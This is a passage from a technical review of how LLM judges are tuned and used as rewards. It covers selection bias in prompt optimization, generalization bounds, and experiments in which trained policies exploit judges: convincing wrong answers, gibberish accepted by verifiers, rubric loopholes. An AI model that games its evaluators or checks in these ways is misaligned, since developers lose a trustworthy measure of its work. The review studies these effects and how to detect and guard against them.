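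The largest grader reached 93.6% accuracy, but this is probably a little high because it was measured on the same 518 replies used to tune the prompts. In a human evaluation, the trained policy avoided unsafe content 97% of the time and refused 3% of acceptable requests. A policy trained on human safety ratings avoided unsafe content 100% of the time but refused 15% of acceptable requests. Both policies were comparable in size to GPT-4, much larger than most in this literature. The comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the prompt tuning contributed.

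### The best of a hundred instructions

Selecting the highest score makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose an optimizer tests 100 instructions on 50 labelled answers, and every instruction is truly 75% accurate. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{50}} \approx 0.061$$

The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring instruction therefore looks about 0.75 + 2.51 × 0.061, or 90%, accurate (an exact binomial calculation gives 89%). The search has not improved the judge, because all the instructions are equally good.

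Real candidates are usually rewrites of one another and tend to make the same mistakes, which shrinks the effect. If the errors in their measured accuracies have a correlation of *ρ*, the expected best score is

$$0.75 + 2.51 \times 0.061 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

That is 86% for a correlation of 0.5 and 82% for 0.8. The shared error can still make all the scores too high or too low on a particular set of labels, but it doesn't affect which instruction ranks first.

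A fresh test set shows that the winner's earlier score was misleading. On 200 new labels, the winning instruction would score 75% on average, with a standard error of 3 points.

If the instructions differ in true accuracy, some of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points around a mean of 75%, and the measurement errors are independent. The winner would then score about 92%, but its true accuracy would be about 78%. About a fifth of its apparent lead over the average is real, because the variance in true accuracy (3²) is about a fifth of the total variance (3² + 6.1²).

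Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect by scoring instructions on 600 examples that the optimizer never used. With Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks, GEPA gave these gains, in percentage points, when it had 16 selection examples:

| Task | Gain on the selection set | Gain on unused examples |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions (TREC) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
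| Classifying bank queries (Banking77) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 selection examples, the two measures differed by at most 3 points. The exaggeration was worse when GEPA started from an instruction it had already tuned, because there was less left to gain. In that setting, with 16 selection examples, the reported gains were 25.0 points on both classification tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. *DLPO* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of about 10 points between training and validation accuracy on GSM8K with another optimizer.

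A larger selection set makes the reported gain more accurate, but it doesn't always produce a better instruction. GEPA's real gains were much the same with 16, 64 or 256 selection examples, perhaps because a small set leaves more of the budget for trying new instructions. Another optimizer, MIPROv2, did benefit from a larger set on TREC, where its real gain rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points. The same statistics apply to a yes-or-no judge because it is also a classifier, although none of these tasks was judging.

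### Six rounds on 54 repositories

Wahi reports a case of this with a judge that rated code repositories from 1 to 5. The judge's instruction went through six versions. The table shows how often the judge's ratings exactly matched the reference ratings across all 54 repositories, and the average error. The counts were calculated from the percentages.

| Round | Change | Matches | Agreement | Error |
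|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed subscriptions | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Agreement had reached 80% on the small subset used for tuning. The paper gives the subset's size as both 15 and 10, but 15 is more likely because senior engineers rated 15 repositories. If the size was 15, the judge matched 12 of those and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

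Overfitting is the obvious explanation, but some of the disagreements on the other 39 repositories may be mistakes in the ratings, which came from a model tuned to imitate the engineers. Wahi concludes that rewriting the rubric achieved nothing and that only the change in output order helped, but the differences are too small to be sure. The first five rounds differ by at most two repositories, and the sixth beats the first by three. A one-token judge gives no explanation, so it can't use the change in output order, which helped most.

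Sometimes no rewording of the instruction is enough. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) tried four instructions with GPT-4o-mini. The instructions changed the kind of mistakes the model made, but none raised its agreement with people to the level of Qwen3.6-27B, a better judge.

The result was more encouraging for a judge of AstraZeneca's drug-discovery assistant. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), experts rated 30 of the assistant's answers on four qualities. The researchers used 20 answers for tuning and 10 for evaluation, and alignment on those 10 rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The optimizer added labelled examples to the prompt but did not change the instruction.

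This is better evidence than agreement on the tuning examples, but it comes from only 40 ratings, four for each of ten answers. Alignment gives half credit for being one step off, so the whole improvement amounts to a net five steps. The researchers had also used all 30 answers to choose the judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from four candidates, which may have inflated both scores slightly.

### Can a short instruction overfit?

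There is good reason to expect that tuning the instruction won't overfit much, because a few dozen words have little room to memorize labels, unlike a network with billions of weights. Agrawal and colleagues found a smaller gap between validation and test scores for GEPA's instructions than for MIPROv2's prompts, which include worked examples. In Wahi's largest set of cases, tuning an instruction for editing contracts raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones.

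Generalization bounds make the argument precise by limiting how far accuracy on the labels can be from accuracy on new data. The simplest approach counts the possible instructions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, show that with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the gap for every instruction of up to *L* tokens is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

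where *T* is the vocabulary size and *N* is the number of labels. But this guarantees very little at realistic sizes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points for a 20-token instruction, with 95% confidence, takes about 183,000 labels.

They also prove that short instructions can memorize labels in the worst case. For 50 labels and the same vocabulary, there is a transformer and a task for which there is usually a 20-token instruction that fits the labels and fails on nearly everything else. The proof constructs the transformer for this purpose, so it doesn't show that an ordinary judge behaves this way.

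A better bound takes into account that most strings of 20 tokens are nonsense that no optimizer would propose. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, used a language model's probability for each prompt as a prior, which is a weighting chosen before seeing the labels. In a standard version of this approach, called PAC-Bayes, the true error of an instruction *h* is at most about

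$$\text{error on the labels} + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(h) + \ln(N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

A natural, short instruction has a higher prior probability *P*(*h*), so its error bound is tighter. With 200 labels and 90% confidence, the bound adds 25 percentage points to the error measured on those labels if ln *P*(*h*) is −17.4, and 48 points if it is −83.3.

Those two values come from *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025), which tuned a yes-or-no question for detecting hate speech with 150 to 300 examples. The paper gave the prior model a sentence describing the task and had the optimizer minimize a related bound instead of the error alone. The optimizer settled on "Is this hate speech?", which had an error of 13.1% on the tuning examples and 11.2% on the test set. The bound was 46.8%, which is far above the test error but still rules out a judge that is no better than a coin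 toss.

Tuning for accuracy alone produced a much longer question that listed race, religion and other characteristics. Its error was 8.7% on the tuning examples and 14.1% on the test set, and its error bound was above 100%, so the bound guaranteed nothing. These results are consistent with overfitting, though the test errors' confidence intervals overlap.

These bounds assume that the labelled examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the data the judge will score later. Eight answers to one question aren't eight independent examples, and the distribution shifts once a policy starts to change its answers in response to the judge. The bounds also apply only to average error, not to whether the judge ranks answers to the same question correctly. The evidence for short, plain instructions is therefore decent, but the judge still needs to be checked on a test set.

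### Splitting the labels

A developer should divide the labelled questions into three parts, keeping all the answers to a question together:

- **Feedback set:** the rewriting model reads these answers and the judge's mistakes on them.
- **Selection set:** the optimizer uses only the scores, to choose between instructions.
- **Test set:** nobody uses these labels until the search is over.

The selection score should measure ranking as well as agreement, because two instructions can give the same verdicts and still rank the answers differently, as wordings A and C did in the previous section. An optimizer such as GEPA accepts any score between 0 and 1, so the developer can treat each question and its answers as one example and score the judge on the share of right–wrong answer pairs it orders correctly. The misordered pairs are also useful feedback for the model that rewrites the instruction.

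After the search, the developer should run both the original and the tuned instruction on the test set and report the difference in accuracy. If the two instructions disagree on a share *q* of *n* independent test answers, the standard error of that difference is at most √(*q*/*n*). With disagreement on 20% of answers, that is 5.6 percentage points for 64 answers and 3.2 for 200. Hu and Tang found that measuring the gain on 64 examples not used in the search removed the average exaggeration, but left a typical error of 5.7 points. A 3-point gain on a test set that small is too uncertain to justify replacing a simpler instruction.

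If the developer resumes tuning because the test result is disappointing, the test set becomes another selection set, and the next version needs to be tested on newly labelled examples.

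## What training does to the judge's probabilities

When a policy trains on a judge's yes-probability, that probability nearly always rises. Accuracy may rise with it, stay flat or collapse. The evidence comes mostly from school mathematics and from policies of four billion parameters or fewer.

### Runs in which accuracy rose

In the RLME run described earlier, which raised GSM8K accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, the policy was its own judge. Rentschler and Roberts computed the probability of "Yes" with the policy's current weights, so the judge changed with every update. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge worked about as well.

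The policy started as a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. It had to put a whole number in a box at the end of each solution, and under the judge's prompt, an answer hidden by bad formatting counted as incorrect. Some of the 60-point gain may therefore come from learning the format.

One comparison in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* kept the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the pilot described earlier, but asked whether each solution was correct instead of who wrote it. The judge solves 96.3% of GSM8K problems itself. The reward was the log of its rescaled probability of "correct", and each run used 8,000 answers to 1,000 questions. These are the average held-out accuracies over three seeds:

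| Task | Before training | Judge reward | True-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 57.9% | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| GSM8K | 55.7% | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| Python programs (KodCode) | 38.8% | 45.7% | 47.0% |
| Database queries (Spider) | 47.9% | 40.6% | 59.0% |

Training on the judge reward gained 13.2 points on GSM8K, compared with 16.2 for training on true answers. The judge reward did better on the commonsense questions, where two of the three true-answer runs started answering with a letter and no reasoning, one of them only temporarily.

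The Spider average covers three runs, which scored 61.5%, 60.3% and 0%. In the failed run, the policy began wrapping its queries in prose, which the accuracy checker rejects. The judge didn't penalize this format and still gave most of these answers a probability above one half. The judge's average reward fell slightly during the run, though, so the policy wasn't exploiting the judge.

Shen and colleagues trained much smaller policies on the judge's "Yes" and "No" logits. Their reward is the sigmoid of the logit gap divided by a temperature, set to zero if it falls below a threshold. One policy, Galactica-125M, wrote short Python programs to solve word problems, and Qwen3-8B judged them. Training on this reward alone, with 385,000 unlabelled questions, brought GSM8K accuracy to 33.1%. Imitating example solutions had reached 25.3%, and training with true answers on the 7,356 labelled questions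 reached 30.5%.

Training with the judge used about 50 times as many questions as training with true answers, so that result doesn't show that the judge is the better reward. On the same large set, treating GPT-4's answers as true gave 36.0%. The judge reward is useful here mainly because it works on questions that nobody has labelled.

Gains were smaller on harder problems. A 600-million-parameter policy, judged by Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 9.2% to 15.5% on the 2024 AIME, from 16.5% to 18.3% on the 2025 exam, and from 11.5% to 13.0% on the 2026 exam. Each figure averages 32 attempts at every problem, but each exam has only 30 problems, so the two smaller gains could be due to chance.

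### Accuracy that rises and then collapses

Rentschler and Roberts saw accuracy drop sharply late in a longer self-judged run, while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times and included lines such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

In one example, Danny orders two burgers at $3.20, two portions of fries at $1.90 and two milkshakes at $2.40, and needs to spend $18 for free delivery. The food costs $15, so he is $3 short. The policy stated an answer of 12 before doing any arithmetic. It then gave the total as $18 and wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. The judge's prompt repeated the 12 as the extracted answer, which may have made the solution look more consistent than it was.

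Accuracy also peaked and then declined within runs of ordinary length when the judge was a frozen SmolLM3-3B or Gemma-3-4B, so self-judging can't be the whole cause.

Shen and colleagues saw similar collapses, but not in every case. On SVAMP, another set of school word problems, Galactica-125M scored 44.5% when trained with the yes-or-no reward alone, compared with 37.4% when trained by imitation. The same reward made CodeGen, a 350-million-parameter policy, collapse, but adding true-answer rewards on labelled questions prevented this.

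How can a policy get worse when every update favours answers the judge prefers? Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work this out for a fixed checker that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let *p* be the acceptance rate and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Accuracy is then *p*(1 − *q*), and over a short stretch of training it changes by

$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} \approx (1 - q)\,\Delta p - p\,\Delta q$$

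The left-hand term is the gain from accepting more answers, and the right-hand term is the loss from a larger share of accepted answers being wrong. If acceptance rises from 60% to 90% while that share, *q*, rises from 50% to 75%, accuracy falls from 30% to 22.5%.

Moya and colleagues identify two influences on *q*. First, accepted wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so the more common they are, the more strongly the update trains the policy to produce them. Second, a change that favours right answers over rejected ones, as tidier layout could, may favour accepted wrong answers even more. This second influence can also work the other way and keep *q* down.

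They also prove that the training record can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. It contains questions, answers and verdicts, and it would look the same if every accepted answer were right. The analysis assumes idealized, continuous training on rewards of 0 or 1, but the point about the record applies equally to yes-probabilities.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports the closest test of a yes-or-no judge reward. Its two policies were Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions. Its eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge was given the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct.

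The reward was the Platt-scaled logit gap, with the scaling constants fitted on answers the policies gave before this training. Wang used GRPO with groups of eight answers, divided the advantages by the standard deviation, and did not penalize drift from the starting policy. Runs lasted 150 to 250 updates of 64 answers each, with two to four seeds per pairing.

The accuracy figures below come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, on 200 held-out problems. The 0.5B policy started at 33% and the 1.5B policy at 61%. "Wrong accepted" is the share of wrong sampled training answers that the judge accepts, at a threshold that initially accepts 80% of right answers. Its later value is an average over updates 101 to 150.

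| Policy | Judge | Initial AUROC | Accuracy at update 150 | Acceptance rate, held-out | Wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 11% | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% |
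| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | 47% | Not logged | 55% → 99% |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 | 44% | 65% → 93% | 54% → 91% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 43% | 78% → 99% | 56% → 98% |

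Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang logged it, but accuracy did not clearly improve in any of the 12 pairings. The largest average gain across more than 20 checkpoints was 3.7 points, about one standard error. Individual runs gained up to 8.5 points, so small real improvements remain possible. With the weakest judges, the policy lost most of its ability. For example, when OLMo-2-1B was the judge, the policy ended up right 2% of the time, and the judge accepted all of its answers.

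Wang also ran the same recipe with true answers as the reward and tested the resulting policies on 500 problems. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points of accuracy (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge reward was the problem for this policy. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so perhaps no reward would have helped it much in 150 updates. Training with true answers at least didn't reduce its accuracy, as training with most of the judges did.

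### Sharper samples

A developer who watched only the accuracy of the training samples would have thought these runs were working. For the 0.5B policy, that accuracy rose from about 22% to between 29% and 47% with six of the seven judges before falling again.

The main reason is sharpening, where the policy concentrates its probability on answers it already favoured. Suppose 40% of a policy's samples for a question are right, and the other 60% are spread over many different wrong answers. Greedy decoding probably gives the right answer already. If training raises the 40% to 90%, sampled accuracy more than doubles, but the greedy answer stays the same.

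Wang checked for this by testing the policies on the same held-out problems with both sampled and greedy decoding after 50 updates with the Qwen2.5-3B judge. Sampled accuracy rose by 13 points for the 0.5B policy and 23 points for the 1.5B policy. Greedy accuracy changed by 0.4 and 3.5 points respectively, and neither change is distinguishable from zero.

Most of the improvement was on problems that greedy decoding already solved, where sampled accuracy rose from 33% to 67% for the smaller policy and from 49% to 79% for the larger. On problems that greedy decoding got wrong, the larger policy's sampled accuracy rose from 11.6% to 21.6%, so that policy may also have learned a little. The true-answer runs also mostly sharpened the policies at this stage, so sharpening isn't a sign of a bad judge.

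### How far a judge can be fooled

Judges start with different false-positive rates, so Wang measures how much of the remaining room the policy uses up. If FPR₀ is the initial false-positive rate, the fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

*h* is the rise in the judge's false-positive rate during training, divided by the largest rise possible. It is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers at the same rate as at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. For the 0.5B policy and the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the false-positive rate rose from 0.265 to 0.86, so *h* is 0.595/0.735, or about 0.81.

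Judges with a higher initial AUROC tended to have a lower fooled fraction later. Over the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between the two was −0.69, with a 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14. This interval is probably too narrow, because the pairings share policies and judges.

However, a judge's initial AUROC only roughly predicts how much it is fooled, and its model family also matters. With the 0.5B policy, the fooled fraction settled at 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for OLMo-2-7B, although the last two had almost the same initial AUROC. Llama-3.2-3B had a much lower AUROC than Qwen2.5-3B but was fooled about as much. Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less.

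In two comparisons by Wang, the judge with the larger capability advantage over its policy was fooled sooner, contrary to what one might expect. Wang measured this advantage as the log-odds of the judge's AUROC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. In one comparison, the advantage was 2.40 for the Qwen2.5-3B judge with the 0.5B policy and 1.49 for the Qwen2.5-7B judge with the 1.5B policy. The fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 updates with the 0.5B policy and about 90 with the 1.5B policy.

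This suggests that a developer should worry more about the judge's quality than its lead over the policy, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two statistically. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it solved problems about as well as the policy, so the study provides little evidence about policies much stronger than their judges.

### What a "yes" is worth

Accepted answers become less trustworthy as false positives rise. Take the 0.5B policy and the Qwen2.5-3B judge again, and suppose 22% of the policy's initial samples are right, its approximate average across judges. The judge accepts 80% of right answers and 26.5% of wrong ones, so the share of accepted answers that are right is

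$$\frac{0.22 \times 0.80}{0.22 \times 0.80 + 0.78 \times 0.265} = \frac{0.176}{0.383} \approx 0.46$$

After training, greedy accuracy is 25% and the judge accepts 86% of wrong answers. Even if it now accepts every right answer, the share is at most

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.86} \approx 0.28$$

By this calculation, an answer the judge accepted had nearly an even chance of being right at the start of training and barely more than a one-in-four chance at the end. This is only an illustration, because it combines accuracy under greedy decoding with a false-positive rate from sampled answers. The held-out answers give a similar figure without mixing the two. The judge accepted 91% of them, and 25% of all the held-out answers were right, so at most 27% of the accepted ones were right.

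### The wrong answers that get through

The accepted wrong answers mostly look like ordinary schoolwork. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly found 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Qwen2.5-7B, the hardest judge to fool, gave this solution a calibrated score of 0.82.

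Wang and an AI agent read 220 answers that counted as accepted errors. In 127 of them, the first mistake was a wrong plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation. In 54 it was an arithmetic slip, and in 28 it was a misread quantity. Most of the remaining 11 were either right answers that the checking program had misread or reasonable readings of an ambiguous problem.

The outputs contained no padding or strings of odd tokens. With the seven judges from the main experiments, accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than rejected ones. A developer who searched the outputs for boasts like those in the long RLME runs would probably have found nothing suspicious.

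The judge accepted some answers of this kind before training. In one problem, the correct population of Sun City is 12,000. Before training, the 0.5B policy answered 14,500 in a short, neat solution, and Qwen2.5-3B gave it 0.32, just above the acceptance threshold of 0.24. After 22 updates, the policy miscalculated 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550 and answered 1,550. This answer is much further from 12,000, but it scored 0.68.

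### A model that judges its own answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same split between acceptance and accuracy with a different training method. Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, wrote four answers to each GSM8K question and then judged them without a reference answer. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected one for each question and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one without using numerical rewards.

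After two rounds, the share of answers that passed the judge had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three seeds. Accuracy on the full test set was 20.9% before and 20.2% after. Accuracy was this low because Zhou deliberately suppressed reasoning by turning off the model's thinking mode and requiring it to return only a final answer and a short trace.

The distance between the two curves follows from the judge's error rates. Let *a* be accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a fraction 1 − FNR of the right answers and a fraction FPR of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is

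$$p = a(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - a)\,\text{FPR}$$

Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the gap between what the judge reports and what is true:

$$p - a = (1 - a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR}$$

Before training, the false-positive rate was 0.651 and the false-negative rate was 0.036. The formula gives a gap of 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches the observed 0.716 − 0.209. After training, one seed had a false-positive rate of 0.906 and a false-negative rate of 0.035, which gives a gap of 0.716. The average gap over all three seeds was 0.735. Nearly all the growth in the gap comes from the false-positive rate, since accuracy and the false-negative rate hardly changed.

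The gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*, because FPR is at most 1. A policy that is usually right can therefore gain little by exploiting the judge. When Zhou let the same model reason at length, its accuracy was 83.6% on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was 0.086.

Zhou uses the starting accuracy to set this ceiling in advance, which works only if accuracy doesn't fall. Accuracy often fell in Wang's runs. The 0.5B policy started at 33% accuracy, which would put the ceiling at 0.67, but the gap reached 0.98 with the OLMo-2-1B judge.

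To check that the judge was responsible, Zhou repeated the procedure but chose the pairs by comparison with the true answer. The gap hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The exploitation doesn't always happen. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

These runs show that the problem isn't specific to GRPO or to dividing by the standard deviation. They used the judge's verdicts without its confidence, so they don't show what a graded reward would have done. The answers that fooled the model also fooled judges from other model families, which is relevant to whether a policy can exploit one particular instruction.

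### Why the results differ

In most of these experiments, the judge reward worked where true answers also produced a large improvement, and failed where they produced little. All figures in the table are changes in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points.

| Experiment | With true answers | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rentschler and Roberts, 4B policy, before the collapse | About 60 | About 60 |
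| *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, 1.5B policy | 16.2 | 13.2 |
| Wang, 1.5B policy, Qwen2.5-7B judge | 5.4 | About 0 |
| Zhou, 4B policy, reasoning suppressed | About 3 | About −1 |
| Wang, 0.5B policy, Qwen2.5-7B judge | 2.2 | About 0 |

If a policy can easily learn to solve more problems, its accuracy rises even if its mistakes also become more convincing. A policy that can't show its reasoning, or that has already learned most of what the recipe can teach it, can raise its score mainly by making its mistakes more convincing. This explanation fits the table, but it remains a conjecture because the experiments differ in many other ways.

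The strength of the judge also matters, but initial AUROC doesn't explain the contrast between the two 1.5B policies. DeepSeek V4 Flash had an AUROC of 0.89 on GSM8K answers, and Qwen2.5-7B had 0.873 on the answers of Wang's larger policy. DeepSeek's figure comes from answers sampled throughout a training run, which suggests that DeepSeek could still tell correct answers from incorrect ones as the policy changed. But that run rewarded the policy for passing as DeepSeek, so it didn't directly train the policy to get a "yes" on the correctness question. The two experiments also differed in learning rate and sampling temperature, and only the DeepSeek runs penalized drift.

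Longer training gives a policy more time to find the judge's weaknesses, as the late RLME collapse shows. But there may be no safe early period, because a policy can get better at fooling the judge while its samples are still improving. In 33 of Wang's 42 judge-rewarded runs, the fooled fraction passed 0.3 before the accuracy of the training samples peaked. The total amount of training can't explain the difference between the 1.5B policies, since DeepSeek scored 8,000 answers per run and 150 of Wang's updates used 9,600.

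Sharpening may also explain part of some apparent successes. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* used greedy decoding on held-out questions, so sharpening alone is unlikely to explain its 13-point gain. Shen and colleagues averaged accuracy over 32 attempts per AIME problem, and sharpening can raise that average. The RLME accuracy curve appears to come from training samples drawn at full randomness. If so, sharpening could account for a good part of the gains in both the judge run and the true-answer run it matched. A sharper policy still helps someone who takes a single random sample from the model, but it would change little for someone who already uses greedy decoding.

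## Whether a policy can exploit a tuned instruction

Most of the training runs described so far used an untuned question such as "Is the final answer correct?" Prompt optimizers usually add criteria to such a question. These criteria raise the judge's agreement with the labels, but they also give the policy more specific targets. A tuned instruction could therefore be easier to exploit than an untuned one, or harder if the added criteria lead the judge to reject errors it used to accept.

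### Three ways a good score can mislead

Suppose an optimizer uses labelled solutions to school mathematics problems to tune the judge's instruction, and it adds the sentence "Accept a solution only if it writes out every step." The judge then agrees with the labels more often. This improvement might not last in training, for three reasons.

- **Luck:** The wrong solutions in a small labelled set happened to skip steps. The optimizer tried many sentences and kept one that fitted by chance, which is the selection effect described earlier. A held-out test catches this, because the rule doesn't help on other solutions from the same source.
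- **Old labels:** Skipping steps really was a sign of error in the model that wrote the labelled solutions. But the policy is a different model, and it writes out every step even when it is wrong. A held-out test on the old solutions would miss this, but fresh labels on the policy's own answers would show it.
- **Exploitation:** The rule works on the policy's current answers, but training then rewards writing out steps. The policy learns to do so without getting more problems right, and its wrong solutions start to pass. Labels collected before training can't reveal this, because such answers are still rare. The developer has to train for a while and label the results, or search deliberately for wrong answers that the judge accepts.

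*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says that a reward has to be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimization will reach, which may be far from the data used to fit the reward.

Rare errors are enough to cause trouble. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a small numerical example in which a model produces five kinds of answer:

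| Kind of answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| True quality | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Judge's score | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The judge's score differs from the true quality by only about 0.05 on average. A random sample of 50 answers has a 78% chance of containing no answers of kind E, so a developer would probably conclude that the judge is good.

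A simple substitute for training is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. With eight answers, average true quality rises from 0.31 to 0.68, but with 1,000 it falls to 0.10 because nearly every chosen answer is of kind E. Tuning the instruction on ordinary labelled answers could improve the scores for A, B and C without changing the score for E.

An untuned instruction can have the same weakness, of course. The question is whether tuning makes it worse.

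### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment that trains the same policy against tuned and untuned instructions for the same judge. The closest work is on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each question. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the fraction of criteria met.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, look for exploits before training starts. One of their examples is a rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their method repeats two steps, for up to seven rounds:

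1. **Attack:** A language model writes an answer that should satisfy the whole rubric despite a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the answer gets full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect.
2. **Repair:** Another model call revises the rubric. The revision stays only if the bad answer now scores lower and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The rubrics were tested on nine sets of answer pairs, with GPT-4.1 Mini marking the criteria. Rubrics that a model wrote in one go picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. A version that wrote trial answers without trying to fool the rubric reached 72.8%, so the deliberate search for exploits accounts for a good part of the gain.

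In reinforcement learning, the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings across three policies, which suggests that better criteria can lead to a better policy. But Yang and colleagues wrote a new rubric for each question without using labelled examples, so the result doesn't show what happens when an optimizer fits one instruction to a set of labels.

Other researchers change the rubric while the policy trains. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model for research tasks, does so because a fixed rubric can't adapt to behaviour that appears only during training. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the method keeps adding negative rules that describe exploits as they emerge. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes loopholes in existing criteria from new behaviour that no criterion covers, and such updates have to address both.

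*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that a policy trained on a fixed rubric exploited it late in training. To prevent this, it randomly leaves out some criteria at each step. These methods all treat fixed criteria as a weakness, but they don't compare criteria tuned on labels with untuned criteria.

### A verifier that became more accurate and easier to exploit

The best evidence that tuning can backfire comes from changing a judge's weights, which leaves much more room for overfitting than changing a few sentences of its instruction. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with GRPO. A program first compared each answer with the reference. If the program rejected the answer, a small language model that also saw the reference could still accept it.

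With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model in this role, the policy's best average score on six mathematics tests was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with the program alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model on judging. On labelled answers that the program had not accepted, the tuned model recognized 62% of the right answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%.

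The more accurate verifier did worse as a reward. The policy trained with it reached a best score of 55.6%. After about 450 training iterations, its reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of its answers fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. When the original model supplied the reward, the reward and GPT-4o's assessment did not diverge in this way.

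The original model also accepted fake answers. When Huang and colleagues submitted them directly, it accepted 23.6% of those made of empty symbols and 20.8% of those made of gibberish. The fine-tuned version accepted 29.5% and 10.6%, respectively. So the policy found its gibberish exploit in the verifier that was less likely to accept gibberish. Static attack rates like these can show that a loophole exists, but they don't reliably show which verifier a policy will exploit first.

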